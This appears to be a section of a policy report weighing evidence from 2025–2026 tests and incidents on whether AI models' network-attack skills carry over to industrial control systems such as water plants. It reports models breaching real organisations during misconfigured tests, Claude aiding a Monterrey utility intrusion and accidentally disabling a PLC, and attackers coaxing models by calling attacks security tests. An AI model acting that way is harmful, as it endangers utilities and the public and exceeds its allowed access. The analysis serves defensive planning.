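How urgently a plant needs its own defences depends on what a model could do once inside. If a model that can take over an office network can usually take over the pumps too, the emergency argument applies to water and power with little change. If its skills don't extend to the control network, owners have more time to protect their controllers than their office computers. Several groups ran relevant tests in 2025 and 2026, but none attacked a working plant, and each test covered only part of a real attack.

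### AISI's simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well frontier models can attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its main range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

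AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

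Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, so luck could explain the difference between the two checkpoints. Luck is less likely to explain Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, because Mythos Preview also got further on average.

The institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to a plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but AISI cautioned that this was little evidence about the model's skill with OT, because it had got stuck in the IT part of the range. In May the newer checkpoint became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

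This is probably the best public evidence that the skill carries over. The obstacle in April was ordinary IT, and once the model could get past it, it could also manage the industrial part at least some of the time. It is harder to say how well it managed that part. The two ranges have different networks and different numbers of steps, and some of the model's seven failed attempts may have ended in the IT part again, so the difference between 3 successes in 10 and 6 in 10 doesn't show that a control system halves a model's chances.

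Both ranges are easier to attack than a real network. Experts built each one around a chain of weaknesses that leads to the goal, whereas a well-run plant may have no such chain. The ranges also had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. In April AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which an attacker already had access. The ranges still lacked defenders in July, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, although the institute has said it is building harder versions with active defences.

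In one respect, the tests probably understate what an attacker could do. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, while the models were still making progress. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so an attacker could afford many more than ten attempts.

AISI also ran two open-weight models on the corporate range. The stronger, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, for an estimated $46 a run. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 a run but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges. No closed model of Opus 4.5's generation had completed Cooling Tower, so this pattern suggests that neither open-weight model was close to completing it.

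Newer closed models score close to the maximum on the corporate tests. Claude Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts in July, according to *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital that relays the institute's findings. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra had an average success rate of 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Results for these models on an industrial range are much harder to find, so the public evidence on control systems comes mostly from older models.

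Irregular also tested evasion, which ranges without defenders do not test. Astra scored 52 per cent, against 51 for its predecessor, while the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 to 100 per cent. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. If evasion is improving more slowly than exploitation, success rates on undefended ranges will increasingly overstate what a model can do at a plant where someone is watching the network. Many small utilities have nobody watching, so an undefended range may be fairly realistic for them.

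### Planning an attack in a simulator

In October 2026, Frenos, a company that sells OT security, asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Six were frontier models, two were American open-weight models and two were foreign ones. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports 16,980 tests. Of these, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan, according to Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (2026).

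For each attempt, the researchers told the model about the target, the access it already had, the actions it could take and the goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a plan, and a simulator checked whether the plan reached the goal.

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a working plan |
|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 per cent |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9, 18.8 and 17.9 per cent |
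| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2 per cent |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2 per cent |

All six models in the first two groups count as frontier models, yet none scored between 32 and 89 per cent. Being among the most capable general models was evidently not enough to do well. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check whether the three leaders also lead on corporate ranges. If they do, that would be good evidence that skill on ordinary networks predicts skill at planning attacks on plants. The published scores also don't show whether the weaker models lacked the ability or refused some of the requests.

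Frenos gave the models information that a real attacker has to collect, which took months in Ukraine in 2015. The 90 per cent figure therefore applies best to attackers who already have the plant's network diagrams and configuration files. Dragos found state-aligned groups taking such files in 2025. The figure applies much less well to a criminal who has just obtained a stolen password.

Some of the plans left out necessary steps or assumed privileges that the attacker did not have, as Key4biz explains. A competent person could catch these mistakes, which makes the weaker models more useful to an expert than to a beginner. Frenos also separated the share of attack paths a model solved at least once from the share of attempts that succeeded. The difference matters because an attacker can ask again. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 36.2 per cent of the time would produce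 at least one working plan in five tries with a probability of

**1 − (1 − 0.362)⁵ ≈ 0.89**

In practice the chance is probably lower, because a model that fails on a particular path once is more likely to fail on it again. An attacker without a simulator of the plant would also have to guess which of the five plans would work, and trying them might alert the staff.

Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers had used a relatively simple setup and that a better one might have improved the models' scores. He also expects AI to help intruders map an industrial network patiently and quietly once they are inside. Both claims are plausible, but this study measured neither, and Frenos benefits when plant owners believe them.

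### Adapting an exploit to a real controller

On 1 September 2026 the security company Forescout published a test on an actual PLC. Its researchers already had an exploit that let them run code of their choosing on one controller made by WAGO. They connected a different but similar WAGO controller to Anthropic's Claude to see whether Claude could adapt the exploit to it.

| What the researchers supplied | What Claude did |
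|---|---|
| The working exploit for the related controller, the target's internal software and the target itself | Identified the target's processor and operating system, and located the known flaw in its software |
| The place in the software to concentrate on, help with reading machine code, and corrections when the model followed false leads | Crashed the controller, then worked out why its first attempts to run code had failed |
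| A switch from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6 after the first model's attempts failed | Made the controller run its code, and wrote two working variants within 12 minutes |

The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have finished faster and more cheaply without AI. Daniel dos Santos, who leads its research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the model "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how".

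Models did much better in the same company's tests on ordinary software. In 2025, 93 per cent of the 50 models it tested failed to develop an exploit, but in 2026 half of the models it tested produced a simple one on their own, according to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*. The PLC was harder because Claude had neither the source code nor a tool for watching the program run on the device. These obstacles are common in plant equipment, so a model's skill with open-source software is a rather poor guide to its skill with controllers. But Opus 4.6 was much weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits for Firefox, so a current model might need less help.

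An attacker who can run code on a controller still needs to do more to control what a plant does. Claude's two variants only made the PLC send messages across the network. In earlier research, Forescout used the same flaw in a scenario where an attacker overrides a movable bridge's safety system, but that took a great deal of human expertise and effort.

The researchers then asked Claude to turn its exploit into a tool for lasting remote control, and one of its attempts permanently disabled the PLC. This would expose a spy, because the plant would notice a dead controller, but it would suit an attacker who wants to stop a service. The 2023 Unitronics attackers only loaded an empty program, which an owner can replace. A destroyed PLC at the imaginary water plant would stop automatic chlorine dosing until engineers found and installed a spare.

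An attacker with that aim would not need the model to understand the plant, or even to follow instructions. This is one reason to be careful about saying that models "failed" a test on industrial equipment. Forescout still expects attackers to prefer easier methods for now.

### Rebuilding attacks on a model water plant

The oldest of these tests used the most realistic plant. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude Sonnet 4 imitate attacks on a detailed model water treatment plant that the laboratory runs for CISA. Defenders imitate attacks to find weak points, then repeat them after each change to see whether it worked. The laboratory estimates that Claude cut the time to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

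That saving would help a defender, and presumably an attacker too. It does not measure the model's independent skill, because the researchers chose the attacks and built software tools that let the model carry out actions easily. Anthropic gives no success rate to compare with the institute's figures.

In a test targeting a water plant, the main example of Claude's initiative came on an ordinary Windows computer. One of the researchers' tools for bypassing a Windows security feature sometimes failed, and on one such occasion Claude used a different known technique instead. Ordinary IT also mattered in Cooling Tower in April, where it stopped Mythos Preview. Much of an attack on a plant consists of attacking office equipment, so a model that improves at that will get closer to the plant's industrial equipment without learning anything about how that equipment works.

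### How far network skill predicts plant skill

The answer differs for each part of an attack.

| Part of the attack | Best evidence | How far network skill seems to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through the plant's ordinary computers | AISI's ranges; the laboratory's water plant | Almost completely, because these are the same kinds of system |
| Planning a route to the goal | Frenos | Unclear, because Frenos did not name the models |
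| Running code on a controller | Forescout | Partly, with an expert's help and an older model |
| Disrupting a controller | Forescout | Well enough to cause damage, even by accident |
| Causing a chosen physical effect | Cooling Tower, at most | Largely untested |

The tests provide much more evidence about intrusion, the first of Assante and Lee's two stages, than about the second, changing the process. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that the second stage is the difficult one. To wreck a refrigeration system, for example, an attacker has to know enough refrigeration engineering to tell which valve settings will destroy the compressor. None of the tests measured this kind of knowledge by itself.

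A frontier model may well have learned the general engineering from textbooks, but textbooks don't cover the details of a particular plant, such as a smaller dosing pump fitted at a waterworks last year. The model would have to find such details in the plant's files or work them out from sensor readings. It could still make mistakes that only show when the process reacts, and the range results are little help in judging how often that would happen.

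Ordinary network skills can also do more harm than a controller test would suggest. Help Net Security describes fast16, a sabotage program that the research group SentinelLabs uncovered, with core components dating from 2005. It spreads through Windows networks and quietly corrupts the results of engineering simulation software without touching machinery, so the damage would come from engineers relying on wrong calculations. A model that can move through an office network could reach this kind of simulation software. Its user would presumably still need to know which results to falsify, and by how much, for the error to matter and go unnoticed.

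The evidence supports the emergency argument fairly well for intrusion and crude disruption, which most past attacks on small utilities involved. Support is much weaker for planned physical damage. That is some comfort to people who would rather limit physical harm first, but the lack of a test is a poor reason to be confident that models can't cause such damage.

### The test that is missing

Developers mostly test cyber capability on targets other than industrial control systems. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four tests of cyber capability for Claude Mythos 5.1, none of which involves a control system. They cover the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, 228 open-source projects, the Firefox browser, and a collection of 869 known flaws, including some in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts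 on the Firefox test, so that test can show almost no improvement in the next model.

To settle the question, a test would start a model in the office network of a realistic plant, with no information about the target prepared in advance. The model would have to reach the control network on its own and then cause a specific physical effect, which testers would check with a simulation of the process. In the water plant, the score would depend on whether the chlorine level left its safe range and stayed outside it long enough for the water to reach customers. Trained staff would monitor the network and the screens, and could switch to manual operation as they would in a real plant. Testers would repeat the attack often enough to estimate a success rate, and would run the same named models on a simulated corporate network for comparison.

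To estimate protection urgency, tests would need to record both how often the attacker reaches the control system and how often an attacker who has reached it then changes the process as intended. Cooling Tower's single completion rate doesn't separate the two.

The testers should also give the task to people with ordinary hacking skills and no knowledge of water treatment, half with an AI model and half without. A model that fails alone may still supply the engineering knowledge they lack. Much of the equipment for this test exists, since Pacific Northwest National Laboratory already has a suitable plant model and AISI is adding defenders to its ranges.

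## What attackers have done with AI against infrastructure so far

In January 2026, an attacker in Mexico used commercial AI models to try something close to a full attack on a plant, from its office network to its pumps. No published test has run a frontier model through the whole of such an attack. Attacks on water systems, refrigeration and reportedly a power plant followed in the United States and Europe. News reports linked many of them to AI, sometimes on weak evidence.

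In the table, AI use counts as confirmed if investigators recovered the model's work or a government agency states as fact that attackers used AI. It counts as alleged if someone with knowledge of the case thinks AI helped but has published no proof. "No evidence" means only that public accounts of the incident don't report AI use. Attackers may still have used it, since a script written by a model can look the same as one written by a person.

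| Incident | How the attackers got in | AI's part | Physical effect | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: water utility in Monterrey, Mexico | Through the office network | Confirmed: Claude did most of the technical work and picked out the control system | None seen | A login page that withstood guessed passwords |
| April advisory, widened in July: controllers in several US sectors | Devices exposed to the internet | No evidence | Disruption and financial loss in a few cases | Not reported |
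| 26–27 July: more than 30 Minnesota communities | Probably exposed controllers | No evidence | Disrupted water and wastewater operations | Not reported |
| July: more than 100 US water systems | Exposed controllers, mostly on cellular modems | No evidence | No significant disruption, according to CISA | Not reported |
| 19 August advisory: Siemens controllers in the US | Exposed or poorly separated controllers | Confirmed by US agencies: AI wrote the attack scripts | None reported | The attackers still seemed to be preparing |
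| Reported 22 August: a British power plant | Unknown | No evidence | A four-day shutdown, unconfirmed | Unknown |
| October: refrigeration at about 700 French sites, and small hydroelectric plants | Poorly secured controllers | Alleged | At least 15 fires, large food losses, moderate disruption at the power plants | Not reported |
| November: refrigeration in at least 11 European countries | Probably similar controllers | Alleged at most | Disrupted cold storage, including at French blood banks | Blood bank staff moved stock to other units |

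### Monterrey, January 2026

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official and civilian data. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos to help investigate one of the intrusions, at the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The public evidence for this case is more direct than for any other in the table.

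The attacker used OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data and Claude for planning and most of the technical work. Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to explore it, and within hours Claude found a server that passes data between the office and the control systems. Nobody had told Claude anything about industrial equipment, but it identified the server as a valuable target and found that a single password protected the login page. It then read the supplier's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control network.

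Without AI, the attacker could probably still have stolen the data, though more slowly, because the techniques were all publicly known. But the attacker probably would not have made an attempt on the control system, having shown no earlier interest in OT and no real knowledge of it, and could easily have passed over the server or not known what it was for. This matters for water utilities because many more criminals steal data than set out to attack a plant. A model that points out the plant may lead some of those thieves to make a serious attempt on it.

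Claude found the login page but had no special skill for getting past it. Dragos judges that current models provide no new OT-specific abilities. It also concludes that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that operators need monitoring as well, which Dragos sells. In Monterrey, prevention stopped the attacker. But one password is weak protection, and Claude's password list included factory defaults, so the attacker might have got into a utility that had never changed its password.

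### Exposed controllers, April to July

On 7 April, the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, US agencies warned of a campaign against much easier targets. CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, describes attackers tampering with PLCs that owners had connected to the internet. They altered the controllers' project files and falsified the data on operators' screens. The attacks disrupted operations at a few victims and cost them money. The advisory first covered PLCs from Rockwell Automation, and on 22 July the agencies added those from Schneider Electric and Siemens.

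According to the security company IOActive (2026), the July update describes one US victim where the attackers changed a controller's program to disable the safety shutdown and alarms, so unsafe conditions could develop without alerting anyone. This is a clear advance on the empty programs that CyberAv3ngers loaded in 2023, because the attackers had to find the safety functions before they could disable them. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, likewise traces CyberAv3ngers' progress from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls.

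The group could have made that progress without AI, because it was patient and had state backing. It spent the 18 months from February 2025 to August 2026 extending its tools from one manufacturer's equipment to several, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026). IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) adds that the group had rented some of its servers more than two years before the government's warning. It probably connected to victims' controllers with ordinary engineering software, and it needed no custom malware.

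The group had tried AI, however. According to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026), in October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers and that had been used to ask ChatGPT about default PLC passwords and to draft scripts. This may have saved the users some time, but default passwords are also available in manuals.

On 26 and 27 July, attackers disrupted water and wastewater operations in more than 30 Minnesota communities, including Plymouth and South St. Paul, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*. CISA had warned that month about attackers locking water utilities out of exposed PLCs. In late August, CISA gave the first national figure. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that attackers targeted more than 100 exposed water-sector systems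 in at least 12 states during July, most often through a PLC that its owner had connected directly to a cellular modem.

CISA said none of these attacks had caused significant disruption. Sabin reports that attackers changed the water pressure in some towns, where officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Both accounts can be true if CISA meant a lasting loss of supply, but a small utility would probably consider a boil-water notice serious.

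The count covers systems that attackers targeted, whether or not they got in, so it can't be compared directly with the 75 devices that CyberAv3ngers compromised in 2023. It still gives a rough idea of how often an exposed system may face an attempt. If 2,000 US water systems had an exposed controller in July (an invented figure), a hundred attempts a month would average one per system every 20 months. With 10,000 exposed systems, it would be one about every eight years. July may have been unusually bad, and some of the attempts may not have been serious, but even one attempt every eight years would be a good reason to disconnect a controller soon.

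The July attacks could also have happened without AI. The weaknesses SecureWorld's experts describe were known long before, and attackers had already exploited them at dozens of sites in the 2023 campaign. AI might have helped the July attackers handle more sites at once, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

### Two reports in August

The best official evidence of AI use against plant equipment came on 19 August. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory with CISA, the FBI and two other agencies, says that attackers are using AI to write scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers. They disguise the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change the program on a poorly protected controller. The agencies think the attackers are studying their targets and practising to cause disruption later.

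The agencies state as fact that the attackers used AI, but outsiders can't check this. The advisory doesn't explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. It also names no model or victim and reports no physical effect. Greig (2026) notes in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the attackers are unidentified. Sabin notes that the device they target has played a key role in the attacks on US water systems. This makes a connection plausible, but it doesn't show that attackers used these scripts in Minnesota or anywhere else.

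A competent programmer could have written similar scripts without AI, because the attackers relied on public software, known flaws and weak passwords. The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time required. If so, its main effect is to let more people attempt attacks and adapt quickly when a defence stops them. The task was also easier than the one Forescout gave Claude, which was to make a controller run foreign code. The attackers' scripts mostly communicate with the controller through its normal protocol, so they add much less risk for a plant whose controllers are properly protected.

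Three days later, The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown. According to Sabin, the newspaper said the attack had no effect on Britain's wider power supply. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the US water incidents, but noted that even the type of plant and the devices involved were unknown. Unit 42 later found that CyberAv3ngers had targeted energy organisations in Britain, which is consistent with the report but doesn't confirm it.

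The public accounts also do not establish whether the attackers stopped the plant or its owner shut it down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did. Too little is known to say whether AI would have made a difference.

### Refrigeration, October and November

The year's largest physical effects came in France, where attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at about 700 shops and food businesses on the night of 11 October. Temperatures reached 50 degrees Celsius for about six hours, and the supermarket chain Intermarché reported losses of tens of millions of euros, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). At least 15 fires broke out. France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that US agencies treat as the same group as CyberAv3ngers, according to Martin's *France blames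 Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026). French authorities also found that the attackers had targeted equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, causing moderate disruption.

Supermarkets are outside the four sectors discussed here, but the attack shows a limit to the argument that damaging a process takes long study. Assante and Lee reasoned that attackers have to learn each plant separately because no two are alike. Refrigeration units are much more alike, so once the attackers knew which setting would overheat one model, they could use it at every shop with that model. Attackers may also be able to repeat an attack across small pumping stations built from standard packages.

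The evidence that AI contributed to this attack is weak. In *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, Sabin (2026) reports an Israeli incident responder's view that AI appeared to help Iranian hackers understand refrigeration equipment quickly. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company that tracks the group, has not determined whether AI played a role.

Claroty, which sells OT security, used AI to recreate six months of manual research on one of the affected brands. It took 28 minutes and about $6 in tokens. So AI could have saved the attackers a great deal of work, although recreating earlier research may be easier than doing it for the first time.

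The attack would probably have been possible without AI. Experts thought it looked easy, and the company behind many of the units said several were obsolete or ran outdated software, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Suspected Iranian hackers had also targeted refrigeration at shops on US military bases that summer, so the attackers may have had practice. If AI helped, it probably let them act sooner or hit more sites.

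Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) describes a second wave in early November that reached businesses in at least 11 European countries, including British meat suppliers. The French attribution doesn't cover this second wave. Staff at French blood banks moved some of the blood to other cold storage, and The Korea Times reports that the attack did not damage blood products. Spare storage and people on site limited the harm there, regardless of what tools the attackers had used.

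It is unclear whether attackers used AI in several other incidents in 2026. Reuters listed a March attack on the Los Angeles transit system among the incidents of the Iran war, and US officials are investigating suspected Iranian attacks on as many as 50 commercial ships. JPMorganChase suffered a cyberattack in mid-November, but nobody has confirmed that AI was involved, according to The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026).

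### AI tools on the attackers' servers

Some of the better evidence from late 2026 concerns the attackers' own computers. In October, Recorded Future found that servers CyberAv3ngers probably uses held a setup for using several AI models through one interface, along with chat programs for Persian speakers. Other servers linked to the group were communicating with servers that host Claude, but Recorded Future stressed that it had not confirmed any misuse. In late November, it found some of the group's infrastructure ready for use but saw no new targeting. The group has therefore probably made AI part of its regular work, but no particular attack can be traced to its use of AI.

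AI use by other attackers is better established, though its effect on infrastructure services is not. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA's alert of 30 November about agentic attack frameworks gave neither the number of incidents nor the names of the federal agencies affected. An FBI alert two weeks earlier listed energy and financial services among the targets of ARTEX, the framework that has drawn the most attention. IntelFusions reports that Recorded Future observed 1,506 servers running ARTEX on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November. Recorded Future doesn't know how many of them took part in attacks.

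Google's analysts saw one framework compare web applications before and after a patch, work out the flaw, and write and launch an exploit without human help. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The same ability could threaten a utility's remote-access server if the utility is slow to patch it. Like CISA, Google found that the basic techniques remain the same. It also found that current frameworks are fast but easy to notice, which should help organisations that monitor their networks.

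Ransom and extortion are a useful comparison because these attacks were already increasing before criminals had such tools. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, tracked about 1,500 extortion cases in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, which summarises a Financial Times analysis. Cases grew by about 36 per cent a year over that period. The company counted about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 41 per cent higher than in 2025, only slightly faster growth than before. None of the cases its team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. These figures don't cover sabotage, and the newest frameworks appeared too late in the year to affect them much. But they give little sign that AI had transformed this kind of crime by September.

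### Developers' own agents

AI models have also entered other organisations' systems without any attacker directing them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The Blaze mentions both companies' cases in its account of the dangers of unsupervised agents.

These cases don't belong in a count of hostile attempts, because no person chose the victims or meant to harm them. But AI was certainly involved, because the developers know which models they were running. The incidents also clearly would not have happened without AI, which can't be said of any of the sabotage cases.

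These break-ins strengthen the evidence on intrusion in particular, because the models found ways into live systems that, unlike the cyber ranges, had no route prepared for an attacker. But the break-in at Hugging Face is not evidence that a model can control pumps or breakers.

Such accidents mean an operator could be attacked without anyone intending it, though they are probably rare compared with hostile attempts. Taking a controller off the internet would protect it from a stray agent as well as from CyberAv3ngers.

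### Frontier capability or ordinary AI help

Most confirmed hostile uses of AI have involved models well below the capability level that prompted the warnings. The Monterrey intrusion happened about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* reports that attackers who use ARTEX mostly run Chinese models, chiefly DeepSeek's Flash line, because they are capable, cheap and easy to persuade to help with an attack if it is described as a security test. Even DeepSeek V4-Pro was well behind the leading models in AISI's tests. Nobody has said which model wrote the scripts for Siemens controllers, but that work doesn't seem to have needed a frontier model.

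Public accounts of these infrastructure attacks support the claim that ordinary AI help makes attacks quicker and opens them to less skilled people. None describes AI finding a previously unknown flaw and using it to reach a control system, so there is almost no evidence that frontier AI's skill with software flaws has already changed what happens to facilities.

That is weak evidence that frontier skill won't matter, since few attackers have had access to such a model. Attacks that used one could also be harder to recognise. A victim may never learn how an intruder got in, and a model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no log with a developer. According to Google, attackers' use of zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026, which could be an early sign of change. But the figure covers software of all kinds, and a single month's rise doesn't show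 that AI found the flaws.

The war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, makes AI's effect harder to isolate. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that geopolitics is driving more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI is. The pattern of incidents fits his view, since nearly all those with physical effects have been linked, at least tentatively, to Iran. If easy access to AI help were the main cause, we would expect ordinary criminals and several other states to be disrupting plants too.

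The owner of an exposed controller has the same reason to disconnect it this week whether war or AI led to the attacks. The cause matters more for multi-year planning, because a ceasefire could reduce Iranian attacks but wouldn't take AI tools away from other attackers.

Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the Russian security company's industrial research team, expects AI to soon give ordinary cybercriminals the ability to attack physical processes, which only a few specialists have had. A good sign that this had happened would be if criminals who had never attacked industrial equipment deliberately damaged a plant with no exposed devices. No such case was publicly known by early December 2026.

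## How long defenders have before attackers everywhere have the same capability

As far as outsiders can tell, attackers in 2026 mostly used ordinary, fairly cheap AI models. The emergency argument is about what happens once they have something as good as Mythos Preview, and it assumes that defenders can make use of the time until then. This time is often called a window. It only helps if repairs finish before it closes, so the repair time has to come off:

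**window = (date attackers gain general access − date defenders gain first access) − time defenders need to repair what they find**

General access means anyone can run a model that capable without a developer watching or blocking requests. Suppose a company gets such a model in April and attackers get one in November. The company will finish its repairs four months before attackers get the model if the work takes three months, but five months after if it takes a year.

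### When defenders got access

Not all defenders started in April. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's announcements. The dates for Dragos and the power companies come from Infobae, and the date for Hitachi comes from Mynavi News' *日立、Anthropicの重要インフラ向けサイバー防衛プログラムに参画* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to a Mythos model |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, mostly in technology; many partners had already used it for several weeks |
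| 2 June | About 150 more, some in power and water, once each met Anthropic's security requirements |
| June | Dragos and Hitachi, which supply plants |
| Late summer | Duke Energy and other US power companies |
| September | Rockwell Automation, a maker of controllers |
| 6 October | Any infrastructure operator can apply, if it passes Anthropic's checks |

Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* reports that OT suppliers and their trade groups were pressing for access about a month after the launch. One anonymous source said the people choosing the first recipients "weren't thinking in those terms". American Water, one of the largest US water companies, was among the organisations that discussed Mythos with the White House's cyber office.

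In June Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It started with these partners because repairing their code first protects the most users. But it also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools, and it had offered them to about 200.

Comparable models reached the public quickly, with restrictions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI added a version specialised for security research in May. By 12 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class that passes cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the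 attacker risk model* found that this restriction also hinders routine defensive work. Fable 5 therefore probably did little to bring forward either date in the formula.

Restricting a model delays both attackers and most defenders. If both groups get the capability three months later, the window between them stays the same length, but defenders gain three months for work that needs no model, such as disconnecting controllers. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* objects that governments have put restrictions ahead of getting AI tools to infrastructure operators. On 12 June the US government went further and demanded that Anthropic stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. 24 Chasa's *Забранен от Тръмп AI успя да се внедри в системите* notes that this affected even Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose agencies were telling their own companies to hurry.

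### How far behind attackers are

An open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview would give attackers everywhere access to the same capability. In July AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It estimated the lag by finding the earlier closed model that each open one matched.

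On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was therefore about four months for individual skills and seven months for carrying a long attack through. The seven-month lag is more relevant to a plant, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

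AISI also warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Testers can only measure a lag after an open model has caught up. As of July, no tested open model had matched Mythos Preview, so they knew only that its lead was at least three months. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly.

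A later test suggests a longer lag for writing exploits. AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was the best open-weight model yet but well behind the leading US models, and it failed at the hardest levels of a test built on 41 Chrome flaws. Exploit writing is also where Mythos Preview most clearly surpassed its predecessors. AISLE's experiments with small models suggest that attackers may already have much of the skill needed to find flaws, but they may still lack the skill to exploit them.

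Other estimates fall in much the same range.

| Source | Estimate | Date it implies for a model like Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Stamos, April | Open models match the leaders at finding bugs in about six months | October 2026 |
| Andrew Strait of AISI, June | Open models may be only five to seven months behind | September to November 2026 |
| Anthropic, June | Many other companies have such models within six to twelve months | December 2026 to June 2027 |

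Strait's remark comes from *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* similarly puts Chinese models seven months behind American ones. None of these sources measures how long it will take attackers everywhere to get the same capability, and Anthropic's forecast is about companies that could release models "without safeguards" but might decide not to.

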